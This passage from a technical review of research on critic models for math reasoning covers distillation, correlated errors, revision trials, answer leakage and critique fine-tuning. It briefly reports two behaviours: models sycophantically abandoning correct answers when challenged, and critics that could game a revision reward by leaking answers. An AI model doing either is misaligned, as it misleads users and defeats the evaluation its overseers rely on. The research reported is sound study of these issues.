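| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7B process reward model | none | 58.5 | 46.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, imitation | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7B critic | human step labels, used as a filter | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, full training | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7B critic | human step labels, used as a filter and a reward | 54.6 | 67.1 |
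| Tang, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | the same model | reference solutions | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | the same model | none | 37.2 | 48.4 |

The first row is the closest to plain distillation. Its student learned from the teacher's unfiltered judgements and scored 12 points lower than the teacher. The teacher's score comes from the ProcessBench results, where it could write out its reasoning. The student only produced scores, which may explain much of the gap.

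None of these studies reports, solution by solution, which errors the teacher and student each found. The comparison would take little work, because the researchers already had both sets of verdicts. Running the teacher twice would also show how many of the student's new catches the teacher could have made on another try.

### Shared blind spots

A student could beat its teacher on average and still learn from it to miss some of the same errors. Using the teacher to double-check the student would then add less safety than expected from their separate scores.

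Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher between models that had the same developer or architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and a Writer model, which have no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99%.

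Combining more models doesn't necessarily correct their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

The effect of a shared model family is less clear. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating quantities. Across four datasets, errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Errors were not distinguishably more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families. DeepCritic's teacher and student are both Qwen2.5 models, so they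 may share blind spots that distillation did not cause, but the family result suggests that choosing a teacher from another family might not help much.

Two critics can also miss the same error because it is hard to see. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check answers from solvers of different sizes. GPT-4o-mini missed 12% of the errors made by a solver with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those made by one with 14 billion, because the stronger solver's errors were subtler. So a student that misses the same errors as its teacher has not necessarily inherited the teacher's blind spots.

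How a critic checks a solution can affect which errors it misses. *Theoria* (2026) compared a verifier that checks whether each step is a permitted rewrite of the previous state with two judges that assess the whole solution. The verifier and the judges were about equally precise but failed on substantially different problems. A student that writes step-by-step critiques might find errors that its teacher misses when judging the whole solution.

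Direct evidence that students inherit their teachers' errors comes from other fields. *ErrOPD* (2026) trained a teacher to cut lists short in 48% of its samples. After 42 training steps with one common distillation objective, the student made the same error in about 25% of its own samples. How much of an error passes to the student depends on the objective.

The most useful experiment for this question comes from particle physics. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small student models to classify jets (sprays of particles from collisions), training each student once with a teacher and once without. In all 30 pairings, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

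The same design would work for critics. Researchers could train one student on a teacher's critiques and another only on the labels for the same solutions, then check which of the teacher's missed errors each student also misses.

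## Whether a critic's feedback helps another model correct its work

Trained critics can help other models correct mathematical solutions, even models ten times their size. But a critic's skill at finding errors only roughly predicts how much its feedback helps. In the trials that support these findings, a solver answers a problem, a critic comments on the answer, and the solver answers again. Some of the improvement comes from the second attempt itself, or from critiques that give away the answer.

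Revision can turn wrong answers into correct ones (repaired) or correct answers into wrong ones (spoiled). The net gain is the difference between the two:

accuracy after = accuracy before + share repaired − share spoiled.

Suppose solvers using a critic's feedback fix 30% of their wrong answers and spoil 5% of their correct ones. A solver that starts with 60 correct answers out of 100 fixes 12 and spoils 3. A solver that starts with 95 correct fixes 1.5 on average and spoils 4.75, so the same critic lowers its accuracy.

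### DeepCritic's revision trial

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter critic by imitation and then on human-labelled verdicts. They tested it with two solvers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each solver revised only the solutions that the critic rejected. The table shows the results on MATH500 as percentages of all problems. Before revision, the 7B solver scored 74.0% and the 72B solver 77.0%.

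| Critic | 7B solver: repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy after | 72B solver: repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 0.8 | 2.6 | 72.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 76.2 |
| DeepCritic-7B | 4.6 | 1.4 | 77.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.2 | 1.2 | 80.0 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 83.4 |

With DeepCritic's feedback, the 7B solver corrected 23 wrong answers and changed 7 right ones to wrong, while the 72B solver corrected 35 and changed 10 to wrong. Differences this large are unlikely to be luck. The untrained critic's feedback made both solvers worse, so training the critic mattered. On 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, DeepCritic's feedback raised the number solved from 4 to 7 for the 7B solver and from 7 to 9 for the 72B solver, but these counts are too small to show much.

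The larger solver repaired 30% of its wrong answers on MATH500, compared with 18% for the smaller one. It may have made better use of the critiques, or it may have needed only a hint that something was wrong. The trial can't separate these possibilities because it had no condition in which the solver was told only that its solution was wrong. An accurate verdict can help without any explanation, because it gives the solver another attempt at the problems it failed.

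### Critiques that give away the answer

The reasoning model in the last row seems to be the best critic, but Yang and colleagues report its results separately because of answer leakage. They told it to stop at the first wrong step, but it often continued to the end of the solution and worked out the correct answer, which the solver could then copy. The revised score therefore partly measures how well the critic solves problems.

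Critiques leak answers to different degrees. Any critique that corrects a line of algebra does some of the solver's work, and some critiques also state the final answer. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that asks how many positive integers x satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. The solution rewrites the inequality as (x + 2)² < 16 and answers 5. The critique correctly says that the right side should still be 20, but then adds that "the correct count is 2". The revised solution answers 2, but because the critique had already given that answer, there is no way to tell whether the explanation helped.

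Restricting what the critic may write can limit leakage. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) uses a critic that sees a correct reference solution, which makes leakage especially likely. The critic's prompt limits the critique to 120 words and forbids quoting the reference. For each suspected error, the critic quotes at most ten words from the student's solution and adds one short sentence about what is wrong. That sentence can still contain the right number, so a careful trial would also search the critiques for the final answer and report results with any matching critiques excluded.

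Another control is to have the critic solve the problems itself. If the solver's revised answers are no better than the critic's own, the feedback may only have passed on the critic's answers. A trial can also include revisions made with no critique, or with a critique of a different problem, to measure the effect of the extra attempt alone.

### Training a critic on 76,000 critiques

Xi and colleagues built AutoMathCritique, a pipeline that produced 76,321 critiques of solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, with GPT-4o as the teacher. To make the flawed solutions easier to critique, they controlled how an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solver produced them, then gave GPT-4o hints about the errors.

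| How the solver produced a flawed solution | Hint for GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| It answered normally, and the team kept the wrong answers | A correct solution |
| It restarted a correct solution partway through, with more random sampling | A correct solution and the likely start of the error |
| It put a chosen type of mistake into a correct solution and continued from there | The exact place and nature of the mistake |

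The team gave GPT-4o no hints for correct solutions, and kept a critique of one only if it marked every step as correct. For flawed solutions, the team filtered by revision, as MMC does, keeping a critique if more than 30% of the solver's ten revisions were correct. This filter favours critiques that give away the answer. Crowd workers checked five samples of 100 critiques and rated 1.2% as low quality, while Wang, Yue and Chen found mistakes in about 20% of their own critiques. The hints and the filter probably explain part of the difference, but the crowd workers may also have missed subtle errors.

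The team trained critics with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on this data. They also taught the 8B solver to revise, using 8,000 examples written by GPT-4. The results on MATH are below, where helpfulness is how often the feedback led the solver to correct a wrong answer.

| Critic | Verdicts correct | Helpfulness | Solver's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.2% |
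| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.3% | 14.3% | 25.6% |
| Trained 8B critic | 75.7% | 16.2% | 24.3% |
| Trained 70B critic | 82.3% | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.6% | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 30.9% | 40.0% |

On GSM8K, the solver's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.3% with feedback from the 8B critic, 76.9% with the 70B critic and 79.5% with GPT-4o. The critics helped most on problems the solver usually failed. Neither student critic helped as much as its teacher.

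GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted many wrong solutions, which hurt its verdict accuracy. Its verdicts were much worse than the 8B critic's, yet the solver did slightly better with its feedback, probably because the solver changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The 8B critic's helpfulness implies that the solver fixed its answers to about 13.4% of all problems, but accuracy rose by only 7.0 points. The solver must therefore have changed correct answers to wrong ones on about 6.4% of problems, which is more than a third of those it originally got right. The same calculation for GPT-3.5-Turbo gives 11.8% fixed and 3.5% made wrong.

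The team also trained a solver to revise its work without critique. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 18.1% to 24.2%, almost the same final score as the solver with the 8B critic. The solver with the critic did better on GSM8K, where the solver that revised alone reached 60.1%. It also did better on MATH when each solver took a majority vote over five revised answers, scoring 30.7% against 26.1%. For a single answer on MATH, though, the extra attempt may account for nearly all of the 8B critic's apparent benefit.

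### When the critic has already helped in training

Xi and colleagues then used the critic while training the solver. In ordinary self-improvement, a solver attempts the training problems several times and learns from its correct solutions. In their version, the critic commented on the wrong solutions, and the solver also learned from any revisions that reached the known answer. They ran three rounds of each method.

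| Solver's training | GSM8K alone | GSM8K with critic | MATH alone | MATH with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | 54.8 | 63.3 | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| Self-improvement | 64.6 | 70.2 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| Self-improvement with critic | 75.5 | 75.8 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

Using the critic in training gave the solver about 11 points more than ordinary self-improvement on both GSM8K and MATH. After this training, the critic's feedback at test time added only 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MATH. With a vote over five answers, the feedback still added 2.7 and 1.7 points, respectively.

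The team suggests that training had distilled the critic into the solver. This is plausible, but the solver may also have run out of errors that this critic could explain, or its revisions may have spoiled about as many correct answers as they repaired wrong ones. Not all of the 11 points came from the critiques, because the method also gave the solver extra attempts at problems it had failed. Removing these extra attempts lowered its accuracy from 75.4% to 70.1% on GSM8K and from 31.3% to 27.9% on MATH.

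### How much a second attempt achieves on its own

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) includes a more complete set of controls, although its tasks were creative writing and research reports. Qwen3-8B revised the same initial texts using different kinds of feedback, and an automatic evaluator scored the texts out of 100. The average before revision was 72.33.

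| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the text | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every text | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different text | +0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B's comments on this text | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's comments on this text | +2.78 |

Revision alone accounted for about a third of the best result. The trained critic had only 8 billion parameters but was more useful than gpt-oss-120B. Its reward came from a judge that checked whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the solver followed it, and whether that part of the text improved.

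In science, a solver can correct many answers even when the criticism contains no information. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained solvers to respond to fixed messages that challenged their answer, asked them to check it, or agreed with it. None of the messages pointed to a specific error, so the solver had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. The team called abandoning a correct answer sycophancy. Even Qwen3-Max, a much larger model, did this on 7.0% of biomedical questions and corrected a wrong answer on only 4.7%, so the feedback lowered its accuracy.

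Xu and colleagues based the solver's reward on both its first and revised answers. The solver got 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for making a correct one wrong, 0.6 for keeping a correct one and −0.1 for staying wrong. The table shows average results for Qwen3.5-9B on chemistry, biomedical and earth science questions.

| Training | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
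| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward based on both answers | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| The same, plus a model that settles the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the solver change its answers more often, but barely improved its choice of which ones to change. With a reward based on both the first and final answers, the solver corrected more wrong answers and spoiled fewer correct ones. Accuracy was highest when another model read the candidate answers and reasoned briefly before choosing one. Adding this model increased both corrections and spoiled answers, so the full system's 55.6% accuracy overstates what the solver learned about handling criticism.

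### Small critics and large solvers

A critic can help a model correct its work even if the critic can't solve the problem itself. Xi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter critic that helped Qwen2.5 solvers with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The benefit to larger solvers almost disappeared on GSM8K but remained substantial on MATH. The critic helped more when it saw only solutions known to be wrong, because its feedback then couldn't make correct solutions wrong.

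*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tested small critics on larger and newer solvers without training either model. Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40% of 60 AIME problems, gave feedback to Qwen3-8B, which solved 72%. After revision, Qwen3-8B solved 75%, a gain of two problems. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, helped the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improve from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The improvement was much larger on IFEval, which tests whether models follow detailed instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

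The study emphasises larger gains on GPQA when the solver gets several tries and needs only one correct answer. With 16 tries, feedback raised the score from 83.8% to 90.4%. But each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 99% with 16 tries. Feedback would therefore raise the score even if it only made the solver's answers more varied.

To test whether the quality of critiques mattered, the team chose one critique per question and used it for every attempt. The "best" critique had previously led to a wrong answer being corrected, the "worst" had led to a correct answer becoming wrong, and a third was chosen at random. The choice was less clear-cut when no critique fit the description. With four tries on GPQA, the solver scored 80.3% with the best critiques, 72.2% with random ones and 68.2% with the worst, compared with 74.8% without feedback. Bad critiques can therefore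 lower accuracy. The advantage of the best ones is harder to interpret, because the team used the known answers to select them and some may have contained the answer.

On IFEval, even the worst critiques raised single-attempt accuracy to 68.3%. This suggests that much of the benefit came simply from revising, but the study didn't test revision without a critique.

It also trained solvers to behave without a critique as they would with one. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on 121 held-out GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but had fallen to 39.3% by the end of training. The peak comes from checking the same questions after every pass through the training data, so it probably overstates the improvement.

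Kim and colleagues varied the size of the critic and the solver separately on 1,000 writing tasks. In five comparisons, an automatic judge rated the larger critic's critiques higher, but the revised texts improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points more on a 10-point scale. In four comparisons with the same initial text and critique, the larger solver followed the critique more closely and improved the text by 0.31 to 0.56 points more. Some of this extra improvement may reflect better writing by the larger solver.

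In one example, the critique that the judge rated higher was less useful to the solver. For a martial-arts story, Qwen3-8B suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and an 8B solver made most of the changes. Qwen3-32B's higher-rated critique proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, but the same solver carried out only isolated parts of it. A small solver working on a proof might have similar trouble with advice to switch to a different method, although this experiment doesn't test that.

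### How well finding errors predicts repairs

A critique helps only if the critic finds the error, the solver acts on the feedback, and the new answer is right. Benchmarks such as ProcessBench test only whether the critic finds the error.

In the RefCritic experiments by Tang, Xiang and colleagues, imitation training made a 14B Qwen critic's verdicts on AIME 2025 solutions much more accurate, but the solver's accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critiques often pointed to the right place but gave vague advice or repeated the question's requirements. *Critique-RL* gives a similar example, in which a critic trained to detect errors finds the mistake but makes a poor suggestion that leads to another wrong answer. After a second stage of training that rewarded helpful feedback, the critic's suggestion led to the correct answer.

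Better error detection still helped in RefCritic. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised accuracy after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%, and further training of the same kind raised it to 19.6%. When the further training also rewarded successful revisions, accuracy reached 21.2%, which is 1.6 points higher. Most of the improvement came from training on verdicts. The revision reward also has a weakness, since a critic can earn it by including the answer in its suggestions.

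Even a correct and useful critique can have no effect if the solver ignores it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120B on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems. In one, a reviewer sent comments to a separate solver. In the other, three copies discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

| | Separate reviewer | Group discussion |
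|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer's warnings were more reliable, but the solver usually left its answer unchanged. Requiring the solver to acknowledge the criticism made this worse, and useful critiques then changed its answer only 17.5% of the time. The group changed its answer more readily, which also made it more likely to abandon a correct one. The two systems differed in other ways, and the group generated about 50% more text, so the accuracy gap can't be attributed to the handling of criticism alone.

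A critic's skill at finding errors is most informative about the value of its feedback when that skill is low. The untrained 7B critic in the DeepCritic trial was bad at finding errors, and its feedback lowered accuracy on MATH500. Among critics that are reasonably good at finding errors, which one helps most can depend on how clear its advice is, how many correct answers it rejects and which solver uses the feedback. Choosing between them requires testing how well that solver revises its work with each critic's feedback.

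## Critique fine-tuning compared with training on solutions

Critique fine-tuning uses critiques only as training text. The student learns to write them, then solves new problems with no critic and no second attempt. In the best-known experiment, Wang, Yue and Chen found that students trained this way scored 3.5 to 11.8 points higher than students trained on GPT-4o's own solutions to the same questions. Other groups have found smaller leads, and in some of their tests training on solutions did better. It's still unclear whether students learn from the criticism or from the correct mathematics that critiques often contain.

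### The original experiment

Wang, Yue and Chen trained student models on 50,000 critiques that GPT-4o wrote of answers in the WebInstruct dataset. Over half of the answers are wrong, because language models extracted them from websites and nobody checked them. Roughly a fifth of the critiques also contain mistakes.

One question asks how mitosis, ordinary cell division, sustains life in complex organisms. The answer correctly lists growth, repair and cell replacement, but also includes producing eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's critique marks the first three points as correct, explains that eggs and sperm come from meiosis, a different process, and ends with the verdict "wrong". The student learns to write that critique rather than to answer the question.

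The team trained three base models (models without instruction training) for one pass through the data. In the tests, each model saw only a problem and a request to reason step by step. The team compared critique training with three kinds of solution training, each on 50,000 examples:

- The raw answers to the same questions, most of them wrong.
- WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o had judged correct. GPT-4o accepted only about 28,000 of the raw answers, so at least 22,000 of these must belong to other questions.
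- GPT-4o's own solutions to the same questions.

The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, Minerva-Math (university-level problems), OlympiadBench, AMC23 and AIME 2024.

| Training text | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Raw answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
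| GPT-4o's solutions | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on the raw answers made all three models worse, as one would expect from text that is mostly wrong. The 22-point gap between raw answers and critiques on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is therefore weak evidence of the value of criticism. GPT-4o's solutions are the fairest baseline, because GPT-4o also wrote the critiques and the questions are the same.

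Wang, Yue and Chen also compared their best model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained from the same base model on 2.5 million examples. Across seven benchmarks, the critique-trained model averaged 48.1, compared with 44.6 for Alibaba's. About four fifths of that lead came from three tests that include science or university-level theorems. WebInstruct covers physics, chemistry and business as well as mathematics, so the breadth of its questions may explain much of the lead. On MATH, Alibaba's model scored higher, 83.6% to 80.2%.

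### The comparison with reinforcement learning

SimpleRL, an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1's training, applies reinforcement learning to the same base model. It averaged 50.9 on five benchmarks, and a version without an initial imitation stage averaged 48.9. The critique-trained model averaged 50.2 and took 8 GPU hours to train, compared with 1,152 GPU hours for SimpleRL.

The 8 hours don't include generating the 50,000 critiques with GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage needs no teacher, only problems with known answers. It also did better on the hardest test, AIME 2024, solving ten of the 30 questions, compared with eight for SimpleRL with the imitation stage and six for the critique-trained model. These counts are too small to rank the methods, but they give no reason to think that critique training can replace reinforcement learning on hard problems.

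### What the ablations rule out

Wang, Yue and Chen varied the recipe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to see which parts mattered.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original critiques | 57.1 |
| Shorter critiques | 55.2 |
| Critiques of the model's own solutions | 55.1 |
| Critiques of MetaMathQA solutions | 53.3 |
| Critiques of NuminaMath solutions | 53.2 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o-mini | 52.0 |
| Original critiques mixed with 50,000 AceMath solutions | 54.8 |
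| Original critiques and AceMath solutions in two stages | 51.6 |
| AceMath solutions alone | 49.7 |

Critiques tend to be longer than solutions, so a student trained on them may do better only because it trains on more text. To test this, the team selected critiques about as long as ordinary solutions. The student trained on these still scored 4.8 points higher than one trained on GPT-4o's solutions, so length alone doesn't explain the lead. But short critiques may also differ in content (they may contain fewer complete corrections, for example), and the team didn't check this.

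The student might also have benefited from seeing larger models' solutions in its input. Training on critiques of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own solutions worked nearly as well, so that exposure can explain at most a small part of the gain.

The method also works on datasets other than WebInstruct. Training on critiques beat training on the original solutions by 15.8 points on MetaMathQA and 5.9 points on NuminaMath, two large collections of mathematics problems. On NuminaMath, where the lead was smaller, training on the original solutions worked better than it did on MetaMathQA. GPT-4o wrote the critiques but not the solutions in both cases, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text's form from the effect of its author's strength.

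A model trained on GPT-4o-mini's critiques scored 52.0, slightly above one trained on GPT-4o's solutions, which suggests that the teacher needn't be the strongest model available. This result has a similar gap, though, because the team didn't test the natural baseline of training on GPT-4o-mini's own solutions.

Adding solutions from AceMath, a mathematics collection, lowered the score from 57.1 to 54.8. Wang, Yue and Chen suggest that imitating solutions conflicts with learning to critique. A simpler explanation is that the AceMath solutions were less useful to this model. Training on them alone gave a score of 49.7, and the mixture's score is about what one would expect from blending the two datasets. The two kinds of training also don't always conflict. An, Ma and colleagues found in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) that a mixture of solutions and corrections worked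 better than either alone.

### How secure the original scores are

The team used MATH-500 to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. MATH-500 is a sample of the MATH test set, one of the six benchmarks, and is also one of the five benchmarks in the reinforcement-learning comparison. This overlap could inflate the results, but it has little effect on the conclusions. With MATH excluded, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques still beats training it on GPT-4o's solutions by 6.6 points. The critique-trained model and SimpleRL still score almost the same when MATH-500 is left out.

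Small test sets are a bigger worry. The average gives every benchmark equal weight, so one AIME question is worth 0.56 points and one of the 40 AMC questions is worth 0.42. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered two more questions correctly on each test when trained on critiques than when trained on GPT-4o's solutions. Those four questions account for almost 2 points of the 6.7-point lead. Minerva-Math accounts for another 2.8, because the model scored 42.3% after training on critiques and 25.7% after training on solutions.

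The Minerva score falls as the model chooses tokens more randomly. It is 42.3% when the model always chooses the most probable next token, 38.9% at a temperature of 0.1, and 34.1% at 0.6. Even 34.1% is well above the solution-trained model's 25.7%, but the paper doesn't show how temperature affects that model. It also reports only one score for each kind of training, without repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

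On Qwen2.5-7B, critique fine-tuning beats training on GPT-4o's solutions by an average of 11.8 points, and by 25.6 points on MATH. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Surprisingly, training on GPT-4o's solutions left the student slightly worse overall than no training, even though GPT-4o was far better at mathematics. GSM8K accuracy fell from 85.4% to 77.4%.

Answer format may be partly to blame. GPT-4o was prompted to end its solutions with the word "Answer" and the result, whereas the test prompt requires the result in a box. A student trained on these solutions might keep using the wrong ending, while a student trained on critiques has not learned a new one. If the scoring program reads only boxed answers, it would have marked some correct solutions wrong. The paper doesn't say how it handled such solutions. The problem can't have been severe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 90.0%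 on GSM8K after training on solutions.

Ordinary solution training can also be a weak baseline for other reasons, such as which tokens it trains on. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) reports that ordinary training gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an average of only 21.0 on five mathematics benchmarks. Ignoring the tokens that were easiest and hardest for the model raised the average to 36.0. These scores aren't comparable with the original experiment's, because the tests and training data differ. Still, the 15-point gain is more than twice the lead that critiques had over GPT-4o's solutions on the same base model.

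### Tests by other groups

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* reports a retest of the released model on five benchmarks, with an average of 48.9, close to the original 50.2. The model's Minerva score was higher than before, at 45.2%. The retest confirms the model's ability but not the comparison with training on solutions, which would require training new models to check.

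Two groups have compared training on critiques with training on solutions. One, mostly at the bank Capital One, trained student models on critiques or solutions from the same teacher, using 100,000 examples of each. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares critique fine-tuning, a baseline for its own method, with training on expert solutions. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests for the first study and over eight tests, five of them mathematical, for the second.

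| Study and training questions | Student | Untrained | Solutions | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Critique-Guided Distillation*, WebInstruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.3 | 43.7 | 41.5 |
| *Critique-Guided Distillation*, MetaMathQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.3 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| *Critique-Guided Distillation*, WebInstruct | S1.1-3B | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.9 |
| *Critique-GRPO* | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

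Training on critiques scores higher in two of these comparisons and lower in two, and no gap exceeds 3 points. The last row is the closest to a replication because it uses one of the original base models. Critiques lead there by 1.7 points, compared with 11.8 originally. Training on the student's own correct solutions scored 34.3, so most of that small gain was available without any teacher text. On Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, expert solutions did better than critiques.

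Both groups were promoting their own methods, so neither had much reason to optimize critique fine-tuning. The Capital One team did use the better of the two learning rates it tried, which was the lower one. At the higher rate, the Llama student's score after critique training fell by 9 points. Wang, Yue and Chen used the higher rate without trouble, but with different base models and batches eight times as large, so the learning rate may need retuning for each student.

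The choice of teacher also matters. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the training text for the Llama student. When trained instead on the original 50,000 GPT-4o critiques, the student scored 43.5, the same as with twice as many Llama-written solutions. On three broader reasoning tests, it scored 36.4 with the GPT-4o critiques and 31.9 with the Llama solutions. That result favours critiques, but GPT-4o may have been the better teacher.

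Critique training can also damage skills that a student already has. Training on the original critiques lowered the Llama student's accuracy at following detailed instructions, measured by IFEval, from 76.9% to 55.6%. After training on teacher solutions, it was 77.5%. Wang, Yue and Chen found a small improvement on this kind of test, from 26.6% to 33.5%, but their student was a base model with little instruction training to lose, unlike Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

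### Criticism or the correct solution inside it

Wang, Yue and Chen explain their results by comparing models to people, who learn by analysing and correcting answers as well as by copying them. In their view, training a model to explain why a step fails gives it a deeper understanding of the problem, which helps it solve others.

The main alternative explanation is that student models learn from the correct mathematics inside the critiques. GPT-4o wasn't asked to solve the questions, but it is hard to explain an error without giving part of the correct answer. The mitosis critique supplies the missing fact, and GPT-4o's critique of the quadratic equation reworks the whole calculation, though incorrectly. The paper doesn't count how many critiques contain a full solution.

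This explanation alone does not easily account for the original results. If only correct mathematics mattered, training on GPT-4o's complete solutions should have helped at least as much as training on the fragments in its critiques, but it helped less. A fuller explanation would also have to cover why the embedded solution works better inside a critique.

One possible reason is that training on critiques changes the student less. A critique repeats much of the candidate answer, which is already in the input. The student can easily predict the repeated tokens, so training on them barely changes it. A complete solution in GPT-4o's style has no draft in the input to repeat, and training on it may overwrite methods that already worked for the student. This explanation fits the Qwen2.5-7B results on GSM8K, where solutions lowered accuracy by 8 points and critiques raised it by 3. It fits the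 Llama results poorly, because critique training there began with a jump in the loss and was more sensitive to the learning rate than solution training.

Training may also bring out abilities the base model already had but rarely used. Wang, Nie and colleagues later trained on critiques of solutions to a single problem, which can't have taught much new mathematics.

Wang, Yue and Chen found that self-critique didn't improve their finished model's results, although a model that has learned to judge solutions should be able to check its own. At a temperature of 0.1, the model scored 78.8% on MATH when it answered directly and 77.9% when it critiqued each answer and tried again after a rejection. In one problem, someone owns a bowl and a glass in each of four colours and may pair any bowl with any glass, which gives 16 pairings. The model once answered that only one pairing was possible and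 approved that answer. It also rejected the correct answer after agreeing that 4 × 4 is 16. The team didn't measure how well the model finds errors in other solutions, which is the ability that is supposed to explain the gains.

An and colleagues came closest to separating the two explanations. They had GPT-4 correct wrong solutions by identifying the first wrong step, explaining the mistake and completing the solution correctly. They then trained Llama models on ordinary solutions plus about 13,000 of these corrections. As a control, they replaced each correction with the corrected solution alone, which kept the correct mathematics but removed the criticism.

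With equal amounts of training text, the corrections still gave better results on GSM8K, with scores of 83.5% versus 82.1% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 65.7% versus 64.2% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Each gap is about 20 of 1,319 problems, and the team reported the best of 20 checkpoints for every model, so the differences could be mostly noise. When the team removed one part of the corrections at a time, leaving out the corrected solution or the explanation hurt results most, which suggests that both contribute.

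In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used no text from a teacher. They had Qwen2.5 models judge their own solutions and rewarded them only for correct verdicts. For comparison, they rewarded copies of the same models for solving the problems. The table shows average accuracy at solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Rewarded for solving | Rewarded for judging |
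|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Practice at judging improved problem solving about as much as practice at solving did, and the 7B model needed only a quarter as many tokens per solution afterwards. The reverse didn't hold. Practice at solving lowered the 3B model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 59.8% to 55.2%, while practice at judging raised it to 65.7%. These gains can't have come from a teacher's solutions, because the students weren't given any. But the students may have learned from their own correct solutions, because a reward for correct verdicts also reinforces solving the problem to check the answer. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues apply a similar reward to programs.

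Other results favour training on solutions. *Critique-GRPO* also trained students on solutions revised in response to critiques. Students trained this way scored 35.2 with Qwen2.5-7B and 59.5 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 34.8 and 54.2 for students trained on the critiques themselves. The Capital One team's method, in which the student reads a critique and learns to write the corrected solution, averaged 46.9 with the Llama student on WebInstruct, compared with 41.5 for learning to write critiques. That method also works better with relevant critiques than with irrelevant ones, so critiques may be more useful as explanations that accompany a correct solution than as something for the student to write.

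### An experiment that would separate them

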